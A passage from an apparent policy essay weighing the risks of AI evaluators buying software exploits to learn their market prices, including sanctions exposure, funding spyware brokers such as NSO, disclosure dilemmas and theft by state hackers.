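Evaluators could learn real prices by buying exploits themselves, but this would be the hardest method to justify. A middleman may hide where an exploit came from or who will receive the money, so an American researcher could violate the sanctions on Operation Zero without knowing it.

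The money could also fund more hacking. A seller may keep a copy of the exploit and sell it to a government that spies on journalists. DeSombre Bernsen links NSO's sale of Pegasus to Saudi Arabia with the surveillance and murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Even a small purchase by a well-known AI company could make a disreputable broker look more respectable to other customers.

An evaluator that bought an exploit would have to decide whether to report the flaw to the product's maker. Reporting it would protect the public, but it would break the terms of most exclusive sales, and other sellers would soon refuse to deal with the evaluator. Keeping it secret would leave the product's users exposed. US agencies have a formal process for weighing these interests whenever they buy a flaw, but a private evaluator would have to decide alone. It would also have to protect the exploit from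 theft. North Korean hackers have targeted vulnerability researchers since 2022 to steal their tools.
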